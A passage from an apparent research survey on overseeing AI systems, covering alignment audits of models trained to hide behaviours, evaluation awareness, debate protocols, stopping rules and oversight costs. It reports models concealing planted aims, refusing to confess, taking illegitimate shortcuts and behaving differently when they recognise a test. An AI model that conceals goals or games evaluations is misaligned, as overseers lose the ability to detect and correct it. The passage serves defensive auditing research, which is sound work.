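The researchers also examined the numbers the models compute on the way to an answer. This helped, but less than the two prompting techniques. A model can refuse to state the user's gender without using what it knows about it, so the numbers computed during the refusal may contain no trace of that knowledge. An overseer who can read a model's internals may therefore learn more by asking an ordinary question whose answer depends on the secret than by asking for the secret directly.

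The way a secret is trained into a model also affects how easily it can be recovered. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models without any unrelated conversations, and methods that read the models' internals worked unrealistically well. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues also recovered the secret word from an earlier model, both by prompting it and by reading its internals, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025).

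These trials can't show what follow-up questions add. Cywiński and colleagues say a person or a capable model might uncover the secrets through ordinary multi-turn conversation, but they didn't test this.

### Longer audits

Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four human teams a model with a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can't repeat such a test because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the test to AI auditors instead. A single agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internals found the aim in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

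Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, withholding information from users who might harm animals, and subtly favouring Russia in discussions of policy. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess.

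The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could hold multi-turn conversations until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then it made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The models rarely confessed, but some gave themselves away through their behavior. For example, a model that flatters everyone will also flatter the auditor. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

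All of these targets were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, and the auditor was also a small model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well today's best models would audit or conceal knowledge. The comparisons between methods are more useful.

Audits are easier when the model isn't trying to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse either of two harmless models. None of the saboteurs had been trained to conceal what they were doing.

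### Depth and breadth

An auditor with a fixed number of questions can ask more of them in each conversation (depth) or spread them over more conversations (breadth). Most audits combine the two.

*AuditBench* comes closest to isolating the effect of broader questioning. Its auditor could use two techniques like those that worked for Cywiński and colleagues, or a third that gave the model raw text to continue. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for these techniques, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of audits, no better than with plain chat. When a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the replies together, the same three techniques succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of audits.

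That is good evidence for trying many different prompts, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The second model may have written better prompts as well as more of them, and the replies it collected didn't count towards the 25,000 tokens. An auditor left to itself also often ignored the technique it had been given, and never used text continuation in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where batches of text to continue succeeded in more than 80% of audits. Those models had been trained on text of this kind, so the method may be less effective on a secret learned another way.

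Anthropic's parallel agents are another case of breadth. If each agent has an independent 13% chance of finding the hidden aim, at least one of four agents will find it about 43% of the time, so breadth alone could account for the whole rise to 42%. With more than four agents, independent attempts should have done better, so either the agents tended to miss the aim for the same reasons or combining the results lost some correct findings. Anthropic says an agent working alone tends to fixate on its early hypotheses. A new agent starts without those hypotheses, whereas more turns with the same agent wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

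Running more conversations gives the overseer more to read. Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. Repeated audits also produce more guesses to check. For one *AuditBench* model that opposes AI regulation, plain chat succeeded in only one of 16 audits. An overseer who ran all 16 would have to find what may be the only correct guess among 160.

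Some behaviours appear only over several turns. One of the *AuditBench* models becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on, which one-question conversations can't show, however many are run. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, is meant for such cases and expands a short instruction into a conversation of many turns. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with 106 instructions on each model and gave the auditor summaries of the 50 conversations that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre.

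With these summaries, the auditor identified models that give way to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 of 64 with plain chat. But its successes with the models that care about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37, and its success rate across all behaviours was 30.9%, slightly worse than with plain chat. Auditors who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those using plain chat, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. The summaries directly described the cheerful model's rising enthusiasm, but the auditors mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to please the user.

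Checking for a behaviour is easier when somebody already suspects it. A third Anthropic agent builds a test for whatever behaviour a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Bloom, a later Anthropic tool, also generates such tests.

Reading the model's internals helped in some audits and hurt in others. For the *AuditBench* models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five tools for doing this raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. After the stronger training, they lowered it by about four percentage points. With one tool, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics, auditors detected the opposition to regulation in eight of 16 audits, up from one. With batches of varied prompts, they detected it in 15. But in the game that Marks and colleagues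 devised, Anthropic found that reading the internals and searching the training data were key to winning.

| Auditors | What was hidden | Limit | Success | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues | A word, an instruction or the user's gender | One exchange, with one guess (five for the instruction) | Over 90% for the instruction and the gender | Starting the model's reply for it, and to a lesser extent reading its internals |
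| Anthropic, investigating agent | An aim of exploiting flaws in scoring | One agent, or many in parallel | 13% alone, 42% in parallel | Parallel agents, internals and training data |
| Anthropic, probing agent | Ten behaviours | Hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 | Not separated |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours | 25,000 tokens and ten guesses | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Batches of varied prompts, and internals for some models |
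| Treutlein and colleagues | Sabotage, with no training to conceal it | A person with an auditing agent | 3 of 3 | Not separated |

Neither these comparisons nor Khan and colleagues' consultancies varied the number of questions in a conversation while keeping everything else the same. A fairer test would have an auditor ask 60 questions in one conversation, in six conversations of ten questions each, or in 60 conversations of one question each, with the same number of guesses at the end.

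That test should also separate two features of a long conversation. The auditor can choose each question in light of earlier answers, and the model can see all the earlier questions. Only the first helps the auditor follow a chain like the one in pointer chasing, and it doesn't require a single conversation. She can ask one question, use the answer to choose the next, and ask that in a new conversation, where the model can't see the earlier exchange. This works unless the secret depends on the course of the conversation, as with the model that grows more cheerful.

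### Accuracy falls when a task arrives in pieces

Starting afresh also helps because a model that goes wrong early in a conversation usually doesn't recover. Laban and Hayashi (2025) found this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, where they gave 15 models the same tasks either complete in one message or with the details spread over several turns. Across six kinds of task, the models did 39% worse on average when the details came gradually. Their ability fell somewhat, but their reliability fell much more.

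Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) note in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still do worse when they receive a task in pieces than when they receive it in a single message. They reduced this gap in small models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, by training a copy of each model that received the task in pieces to imitate a copy that saw it all at once. Afterwards the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

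This result supports the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that models get lost because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lack ability. If the models had been unable to do the tasks, copying themselves wouldn't have helped.

The models in these experiments were trying to help, and their tasks had incomplete instructions, so the results don't show that an audit would lose 39% of its accuracy. A developer who asks about ten unrelated functions one at a time may lose no accuracy. It is riskier for her to describe the parser in one message, mention the server's memory limit four messages later, and then ask whether the program is safe, because the agent may have settled on an answer before it knew about the limit. She would probably do better to put everything she has learned into one message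 and ask again in a new conversation.

### Answers that change because someone keeps asking

A model may also change its answer without learning anything new, as AI judges in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* did when researchers merely asked them to reconsider. So if an agent reports a flaw only after a developer has asked "Are you sure?" five times, the developer can't tell whether the agent has revealed something it knew or abandoned a correct answer under pressure. None of the audits described here measured how often this happens.

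*AuditBench* shows how much false confessions can hinder an audit. In one set of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues altered the models' internal activity in a way intended to make them more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, the auditors investigated those faults, and the success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. An overseer should be just as suspicious of a confession obtained by verbal pressure, though that is a different method. She can test a specific claim, such as that a particular input crashes the parser, but not a vague admission that the code "may have issues".

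### When the model recognises the test

A long series of questions may also reveal that the conversation is a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

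*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's search for signs, in the internals of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, that recognising a test affected what the model did. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The objection in the post's title is fair, because these figures don't show whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

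*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and these numbers come from a single task.

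Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

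This may not conflict with the Fable result, because the sentence in that experiment also hinted at the objective by saying that the benchmark measured behaviour.

If the objective matters most, long conversations risk revealing what the developer suspects. One question about a missing log could come from anyone, but after twenty the agent can probably guess the reason for them. This is an inference, since none of these studies tracked recognition turn by turn. If it is right, asking the twenty questions in separate conversations would reveal less.

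An overseer also can't assume that the agent will mention its suspicions in its written reasoning. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so it isn't known how often models do it unprompted.

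Another approach is to make the test harder for the model to recognise. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that simulates a realistic deployment. But the longer the simulation runs, the more details it has to get right.

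## What a one-shot or cut-off test can show

A developer asks her agent whether anything is wrong with the parser. She asks twice more in different words, hears of no problem and ships the program. A sceptic might tell her that the test was worthless, arguing as follows:

1. Some private knowledge needs k rounds to surface.
2. Her test stopped before round k.
3. A clean result is therefore no evidence that nothing is hidden.

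The same argument applies to a one-shot test, which judges a system on a single answer to each prompt, and to a debate with a preset number of speeches. But the argument's first premise is true less often than the theory of long exchanges might suggest, and its conclusion follows only if the knowledge could not have reached the overseer sooner.

### Whether the knowledge needs k rounds

Many exchanges take many rounds because the parties are limited in what they can say. The muddy children need k rounds because they can only answer yes or no. But an honest agent that already knows about the flaw can describe it in its first answer, if the developer asks a broad enough question and allows a long enough reply.

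Some problems are hard under every protocol. In pointer chasing, where each party's table gives the next place to look in the other's, removing one message can multiply the number of bits needed by hundreds. But one party can still send its whole table at once, so the first premise should be that some knowledge needs k rounds when messages are short. The sceptic's argument applies much more strongly to a test that accepts only a verdict than to one that lets the agent write ten pages.

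The premise is stronger when the agent has interests of its own. Economists use "cheap talk" for conversation that is non-binding and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. Aumann and Hart (2003) showed in *Long Cheap Talk* that a long conversation of this kind can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information.

*Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) studies an expert who knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a listener who has to guess it. The listener wants to be right, but the expert wants the guess to be too high by an amount b. If b is 0.3, the listener learns nothing from a single message, because the expert would always gain by exaggerating and the listener knows it. The expert can credibly reveal something if there is a second message and a lottery that may end the conversation before it. For any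 b from 1/8 to about 0.354, each extra round allows a more accurate guess on average, no matter how many rounds came before. Above that range, the listener learns nothing from conversations of this type.

The mathematics is the same for an agent that wants its code shipped and so would understate the risk instead of exaggerating it. The result covers only evenly spread numbers and one class of conversation, but it shows that a one-shot question to a biased informant can fail completely when a longer exchange would partly succeed.

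### What three clean rounds are worth

The developer rarely knows k, so she can't tell whether her test stopped too early. She can still ask how likely a clean result would be if the agent were hiding something.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 agents are hiding a flaw (a prior of 10%), and each round has a 20% chance of exposing it. The first round exposes 20 of the 100, the second 16 of the remaining 80, and the third about 13 of the remaining 64. That leaves about 51 agents with a hidden flaw and a clean result, along with the 900 without a flaw. The chance that an agent with a clean result is hiding a flaw is therefore 51 in 951, or about 5.4%.

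If the flaw can emerge only at round five, all 100 agents pass the first three rounds and the probability stays at 10%. The sceptic is right in that case. The table compares this case with some others.

| How a hidden flaw comes out | After 1 clean round | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance in every round | 8.2% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| One flaw in five comes out in round 1, the rest never | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
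| Always in round 5, never before | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Half behave as in the first row, half as in the third | 9.1% | 7.7% | 1.8% |

The first two rows look identical after one round. An overseer who knows only that one question exposes 20% of flaws therefore can't assume that a second will expose 20% of the rest, since it may get the same denial.

In the last row, three clean rounds also change which flaws are likely to remain. About two-thirds of those still hidden emerge only in round five, so testers who have found nothing should next look for the kinds of flaw their test has been worst at finding.

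These figures assume that an agent with nothing to hide always passes. If such an agent had a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm in each round, three clean rounds would leave the probability at 6.2% instead of 5.4%.

Auditors using plain chat identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of Sheshadri and colleagues' audits. If an audit that found nothing were treated as one of these failures, it would lower a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour to 6.7%. With the best tool, the suspicion would fall to 4.5%, and for the models that were hardest to audit, only to 8.0%. This conversion is rough because the auditors knew that every model had something to find and never had to declare one clean.

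### Agreement as a signal to stop

An overseer who doesn't know k might decide to stop once the answers settle. Aaronson points out that this can go wrong even between two honest reasoners. For any step t, there may be a case where they nearly agree for the first t − 1 steps and then disagree sharply at step t, so no fixed stopping time is safe in every case.

A small change to his chain of random signs produces such a case. The agent holds the signs x₁ to x₅, each +1 or −1, and the developer holds y₁ to y₅. They want to estimate

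1/2 + 0.001(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + … + y₄x₅) + 0.4x₅y₅.

Each message lets the listener work out one more term. For the first eight messages, the two estimates stay a tenth of a percentage point apart. The ninth message reveals x₅ to the developer, who then works out the last term and changes her estimate by 40 percentage points. Any rule that stopped the discussion after a few nearly equal estimates would have missed this change.

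Long agreement can even be a sign that the estimate is about to change. In Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis' example of a jump from 1/4 to 3/4, four turns of agreement on 1/4 occur about a fifth of the time under the prior, and the agreement always ends on the fifth turn. The estimate then moves to 3/4 in a third of those cases and to 0 in the rest.

Aaronson calls his cases perverse and thinks it would be unfair to penalise the parties for them. These cases may be rare in practice, and if so, agreement could still be a useful signal. Researchers can test whether it is by using questions with known answers, as Morandi (2026) did in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*.

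In Morandi's system, three AI models discuss a question, and after each round a judge model scores their agreement from 0 to 1. The stopping rule compares how often such a score occurs in discussions that have usefully converged with how often it occurs in those that haven't. It adds up this evidence over the rounds and ends the discussion when the total is strong enough either way, or after eight rounds. Morandi first set the rule using 40 questions of each type.

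On school mathematics problems, discussions under the stopping rule lasted 1.01 rounds on average and used about a quarter as many model calls as a fixed five rounds. They got 97% of the answers right, compared with 99% after five rounds. On multiple-choice questions, the models agreed just as strongly when they were wrong, so the scores did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 99.5% of discussions ran to the eight-round limit. Accuracy was about the same as with five rounds (94.2% and 93.8%), but the amount of computation doubled. The trial on 40 questions had already shown that the scores were uninformative, so a small trial like this is a useful precaution for anyone who plans to stop discussions when the models agree.

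### Debates that stop in the middle of an argument

A debate that runs out of time leaves the judge with a claim that is still in dispute. In the debate about the number of primes below 2²⁰, each round halves the range of numbers in dispute, so twenty rounds reduce it to one number. Stopping after ten rounds leaves 1,024 numbers that the judge would have to check herself, and stopping after three leaves 131,072.

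If the overseer can't check Alice's claim herself, she needs a rule for disputes that are unfinished when time runs out, and both obvious rules can be abused. Accepting the claim by default lets a dishonest Alice win by making her argument long, while rejecting it by default lets a dishonest Bob win by objecting to everything.

Irving and colleagues suggest a third verdict, that the question will take too long to settle. In a debate limited to 100 moves, Alice may claim this, and Bob then tries to win within the limit while she tries to delay. If he wins, he has shown that the question could be settled in time. Otherwise, her claim stands. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if this claim always succeeds, and that in some cases no short debate can prove that a longer one is needed.

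The last speaker also has an advantage, because nobody can answer them. Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits gives some idea of its size. Two programs argued about which digit was in an image by taking turns to reveal six pixels to a judge program. The honest player won 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved last. When the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest player won 87.4% moving first and 90.4% moving last. Making the liar commit helped the honest player in both positions and removed most of the advantage of moving last.

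Another remedy is to have both sides speak at once. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used simultaneous speeches in its three-round debates because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. With simultaneous speeches, though, neither side can answer the other's final speech. The number of rounds was also fixed, so the results can't show whether three was enough.

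Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, work out what a judge can do when she knows in advance that a debate will be too short. Five facts each favour one of two debaters, and the judge wants to side with whoever has at least three. She has time to hear only two facts. The debaters know all five and can't misstate them, but each mentions only facts in their own favour. There are 32 possible combinations, and the rules determine how many of them lead to a wrong verdict:

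| Rule | Wrong verdicts in 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks, and any two favourable facts win | 10 |
| One debater speaks, and must show two facts from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5} | 4 |
| Both debaters state one fact at the same time, under the best rule | 5 on average |
| One debater states a fact and the other replies, under the best rule | 3 |

The reply is useful because it also shows what the second debater could not say. Under one of the best rules, the only winning reply to fact 1 is fact 2, so a debater who replies with fact 4 in effect admits that fact 2 favours the opponent.

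Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a two-move debate in which the judge always reaches the right verdict. The first debater lists three facts as favourable, and the second wins only by proving that one of them isn't. The judge checks a single fact, as in cross-examination. The second debater still has the last word, but this does no harm because the judge can see whether what they say is true.

### Who ends the conversation

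Judges who choose when to stop sometimes stop too soon. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The judges could end a debate after any round, and each extra round slightly reduced their score. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and the judges were right 84% of the time.

Judges stopped early in a third of the debates they got wrong. In 25% they stopped after a single round, and in 8% they stopped immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. This seems sensible, but there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, and judges may have stopped just as early in many of the debates they got right.

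The same judges appear to have let consultancies run too long. Each round carried a scoring penalty of 0.05 bits. An average round of debate moved the judges 0.09 bits towards the right answer, but an average round of consultancy moved them only 0.01 bits. In consultancy, they would have scored better on average by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start and stopping there.

Khan and colleagues used a fixed length partly because of the early stopping that Michael and colleagues had found. They chose three rounds because that gives a human judge two chances to intervene.

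A fixed limit also did well in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), where AI agents discussed questions with randomly chosen peers. Stopping at round three gave higher average accuracy and used fewer tokens than running every round or using either of two stopping rules based on the agents' answers. The differences in accuracy between round three and rounds two, four and five were small enough to be noise.

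Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, trained a model to decide when a discussion between two agents should stop. In training, it earned a reward for stopping once either agent had given the correct answer. Averaged over five sets of questions, it reached 57.3% accuracy with one small model and 60.8% with another. The alternatives included voting, stopping at consensus and an untrained judge, and the best results among them were 53.1% and 58.1%. The trained moderator also chose the final answer, so its advantage may have come from choosing better answers rather than from better timing. The agents were cooperating in all these discussions, so the results are little evidence of how long it takes to expose something an agent is hiding.

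The case for a random ending comes from theory. In the simplest version of Chen and colleagues' conversation, the expert first says whether the number is in a middle range. If he says it isn't, a lottery that neither side controls may end the conversation. If it does, the listener has to guess without knowing whether the number is low or high. If the conversation continues, the expert says which it is. The risk of an early end deters him from denying that a number is in the middle range just to push the guess up.

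A simpler use of random endings, for an overseer who runs many tests, is to let some of them run long. If each round has a 20% chance of being the last, the average length is five rounds, but 13% of tests reach round ten. Those tests might catch a secret that takes ten rounds to come out, which a fixed five-round test can't do. The agent also can't save a misleading argument for the last turn, because it doesn't know which turn that will be. The overseer should still judge each result by the number of rounds that test lasted. Nobody appears to have tried random endings in tests of AI systems.

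She could also control what the agent learns before each question. *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* studies a listener who chooses a series of tests whose results only the expert sees. With a suitable sequence, the expert has reason to report each result truthfully, and the listener can learn the answer very precisely over part of its range. A developer might have the agent run one check at a time and report the result before starting the next. This only works if the agent doesn't already know the answer.

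### When one exchange is enough

One exchange is enough to show that a flaw exists if the answer contains something the developer can check, such as an input that crashes the parser. This is true whether or not the agent is honest.

A one-shot or cut-off test must meet more conditions to show that there is no flaw than to show that there is one. The agent must already have worked out the answer, and the developer must be able to describe what she is looking for. The agent also needs enough space to give its evidence and no reason to hide it, and the behaviour can't be one that appears only late in a conversation. A coding agent reviewing its own short function may meet all of these conditions, but one that has to combine its findings with another team's private records doesn't, because it hasn't yet worked out the answer.

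An overseer who can't rely on the agent's honesty needs to know how often the test catches secrets that researchers have planted in similar models. A one-shot test that catches 95% of them and finds nothing in the agent would lower a 10% suspicion to about 0.6%, but only if the agent hides things no better than those models do. A test that catches all 30 of 30 planted secrets could still miss 10% of secrets in general, since a test with that miss rate would get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

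A report of a short test should therefore state:

- how many rounds it ran, who or what ended it, and how long the answers could be;
- what kinds of secret it looked for, how many of each kind researchers had planted in trials, and what share the test had caught by each round;
- how often it raised false alarms about harmless systems;
- for a debate, which claim was still in dispute at the end, who spoke last, and what probability the judge gave after each speech.

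The judge's probabilities are included because Irving and colleagues propose asking for her opinion at several points to see whether a debate is converging. If her view still swings after every speech as the debate ends, the verdict depends on where the debate happened to stop.

For the three-round test with a 20% chance of exposure per round, the developer could report that it catches about 49% of flaws of the kind tested, and that finding no flaw lowers a 10% suspicion to 5.4%. She should add that the test would not catch a flaw that emerges only in round five.

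## Setting an oversight budget

An overseer with two weeks and one specialist has to choose which protocols to run. The table gives one bound for each of the main ones. The protocols in the first seven rows require truthful parties, and the rest are designed for an agent that may lie.

| Protocol | Unit | Bound | Main assumptions | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy children | Rounds | k, for k muddy children | Perfect reasoners, yes-or-no answers, a public opening statement | Each muddy child learns that she is muddy |
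| Exchange of estimates | Messages | At most 1/(δε²) | Bayesians with a common prior | (ε, δ)-agreement |
| Exchange between calibrated parties | Messages | At most 1/(ε²δ) | Many cases with known outcomes | Agreement within ε on a fraction 1 − δ of days |
| Exchange without a common prior | Messages | O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) | Messages that keep ruling out possibilities | Agreement among N parties on M quantities |
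| Exact estimates from substitutable evidence | Rounds | At most 2/ε | A common prior and strict substitutes | At most nε bits missing among n members |
| Unrestricted yes-or-no questions | Answers | log₂ n, all in one round | A source that knows the answer | The right one of n possibilities |
| Pointer chasing | Messages | k short ones, or at least n/8 bits with one fewer | Two tables of n entries, no errors allowed | The end of a chain of k steps |
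| Sum-check | Rounds | n, for n variables | An explicit formula of degree d and unpredictable questions | A false total survives with probability at most nd/\|F\| |
| Halving debate | Rounds | log₂ T, for T steps | An opponent who can tell which half is wrong | A correct verdict |
| Cross-examination | Bits read | log₂(size) + 3 | A full written computation and an opponent who can find any flaw | A correct verdict |
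| Doubly-efficient debate | Human judgements | 1, in one round | A complete written argument and judges who agree | A correct verdict |
| Prover-estimator debate | Rounds | d, with one judgement per debate | A stable argument whose sub-claims Alice can answer | Honest play wins on average over many questions |
| Random line of evidence | Runs of d rounds | About ρ^d log n | A stable argument whose sub-claims Alice can answer | A correct verdict with high probability |

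### Why the smallest number isn't the best buy

At ε = δ = 0.1, an exchange of estimates takes up to 1,000 messages, while cross-examining a circuit of a million gates requires reading 23 bits. The ratio of these figures doesn't measure how much better cross-examination is. The 1,000 messages are an upper bound that most conversations would never reach, and the exchange produces only agreement. Cross-examination produces a correct verdict, but the 23 bits don't include the million bits that Alice had to write.

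Constant factors can also matter more than the rates. The version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for varied raters needs about 20 million ratings of one step, even when the conclusion is not very sensitive to those ratings. At a minute each, they would take about 167 working years.

Most of the entries are upper bounds, so better protocols may exist. For a circuit about as large as its data, the figure for cross-examination is close to the proven minimum of log₂ n bits. Proving that a judge would need many more bits would also be hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if some problem in NP required reading log₂ n + 6 bits, it would need circuits of at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n.

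The assumptions are more useful than the bounds for a first choice. If the agent may lie, the overseer can rule out the first seven rows, however small their bounds. If the question depends on human judgement, she can rule out the sum-check too. It makes sense to compare bounds only among the rows that remain.

### A formula with three prices

A rough cost for any of the remaining protocols is

cost = w × rounds + j × items read + c × messages,

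where w is the price of waiting for one round, j is the price of the judge's time for one item, and c is the average computing cost of a message.

Take a claim that rests on 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576. An item here is one step, together with the values it uses. The judge can check the claim in three ways:

- In full reading, Alice writes out every step in one message and the judge reads them all.
- In repeated halving, Alice and Bob narrow the dispute to one step in 20 rounds, sending 40 short messages. Software keeps track of the disputed half, so the judge reads only the last step.
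- In cross-examination, Alice writes out every step, Bob names a faulty one, and the judge reads it. That takes one round and two messages.

Suppose the judge's time costs $60 an hour and she needs a minute per step, so j is $1. If the debaters are AI systems that complete a round in a minute while she waits, w is also $1. A short message costs about a cent, which is what Arcadia Alignment paid for each piece of debate text. A message containing a million steps might cost $300, and Bob's reply another $30 because he has to read it.

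| Prices | Full reading | Halving | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1,048,877 | **$21** | $332 |
| Each round takes a day and costs $200 | $1,049,076 | $4,001 | **$531** |
| A specialist needs $50 of time per step | $52,429,101 | **$70** | $381 |
| Writing out the steps costs $3, and Bob's reply 30 cents | $1,048,580 | $21 | **$5.30** |
| The same, and a program checks the steps almost for free | **$4.00** | $20.40 | $4.30 |

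Halving is the best method when replies are quick and long messages are expensive. At the computing prices in the first row, it remains better than cross-examination until a round costs about $17, or 17 minutes of the judge's time. A round could easily take longer than that if the debaters had to run experiments or a person had to approve each release of records. If the judge's reading time is expensive, that rules out full reading, but it doesn't help to choose between halving and cross-examination, because each gives the judge only one step to read.

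Full reading is cheapest only if reading costs almost nothing, and even an AI judge may cost too much. Arcadia's judge, which answered with a single token, cost about $3 for roughly 52,500 verdicts. At that price, judging a million steps would cost about $60, twice as much as Bob's reply in the first row. If the judge wrongly objected to one step in a thousand, the overseer would also have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

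The formula leaves out the cost of a wrong verdict. Full reading doesn't depend on an opponent, but the cheaper methods fail if Bob can't find the flaw, so a $21 debate about an obfuscated argument may be worth nothing.

### When a little checking made debate worse

In these examples, the judge's reading is always useful because the debaters have already found the step that matters. It may not always be useful if she has to choose what to check.

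A small experiment in 2026 varied how much a judge could check. It used page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions that each required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. They held three debates per question, 318 in all.

The judge saw only the debate. It could then ask another copy of the model, which had the description, whether the description supported a particular assertion. The copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller 8B model. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

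| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge made about five times as many mistakes with two checks as with none. The smaller judge also made more mistakes with checks, although its increases with one check and with five are small enough to be chance.

In about 60% of the cases where checking turned the larger judge's correct verdict into a wrong one, the checker had rejected a statement that was true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government body had paid a penalty without dispute. The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the checker should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no", and the judge held this against the honest debater.

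The smaller judge usually failed in another way. In about 80% of such cases, it checked a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of that debater's argument.

A better checker might therefore fix most of the larger judge's problem but not the smaller one's. The larger judge also had almost no room to improve, since it was already right 98.1% of the time without knowing anything about these worlds, perhaps because the wrong answers were easy to recognise from the arguments. Checking didn't help the smaller judge even though it had room to improve.

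The perfect score with 20 checks is weak evidence that more checking solves the problem. It comes from only 39 debates, and a judge with a 5.3% error rate would decide all 39 correctly about 12% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues' judges also made faulty checks, but when debate helped them, they had nearly always tested the critic's claim before reaching a correct verdict. A critic who says "try it with three nodes" has already chosen what the judge should check. The judge in the fictional worlds had to choose what to check from six speeches, which may be why a few checks did it more harm than good. No one has tested this explanation by letting the opponent choose the checks in the same debates.

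### What a verdict costs in human time

All the judges in that experiment were AI models, so it doesn't show how long a person would have taken. Speeches in its published sample run to about 350 words each, which allows a rough estimate. At 250 words a minute, a person would need eight or nine minutes to read six speeches, or about 2,100 words. If each check against a source document took two minutes, five checks would add ten minutes, more than doubling the total.

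If the judge's time costs $1 a minute, reading the debaters' six speeches costs about $8, while producing them costs about six cents. Most of the expense of a longer debate is therefore the judge's time. An extra round of two speeches takes her nearly three minutes to read, and she may need more time to decide whether it changes anything.

Michael and colleagues penalized human judges' scores for each round, which also puts a value on the judges' time. But the researchers chose the size of the penalty, so it doesn't show how many minutes a round took. Anyone who runs debates with people could record the time spent on each speech and each check, then use those times to measure j in the formula instead of guessing it.

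### How long evaluators get

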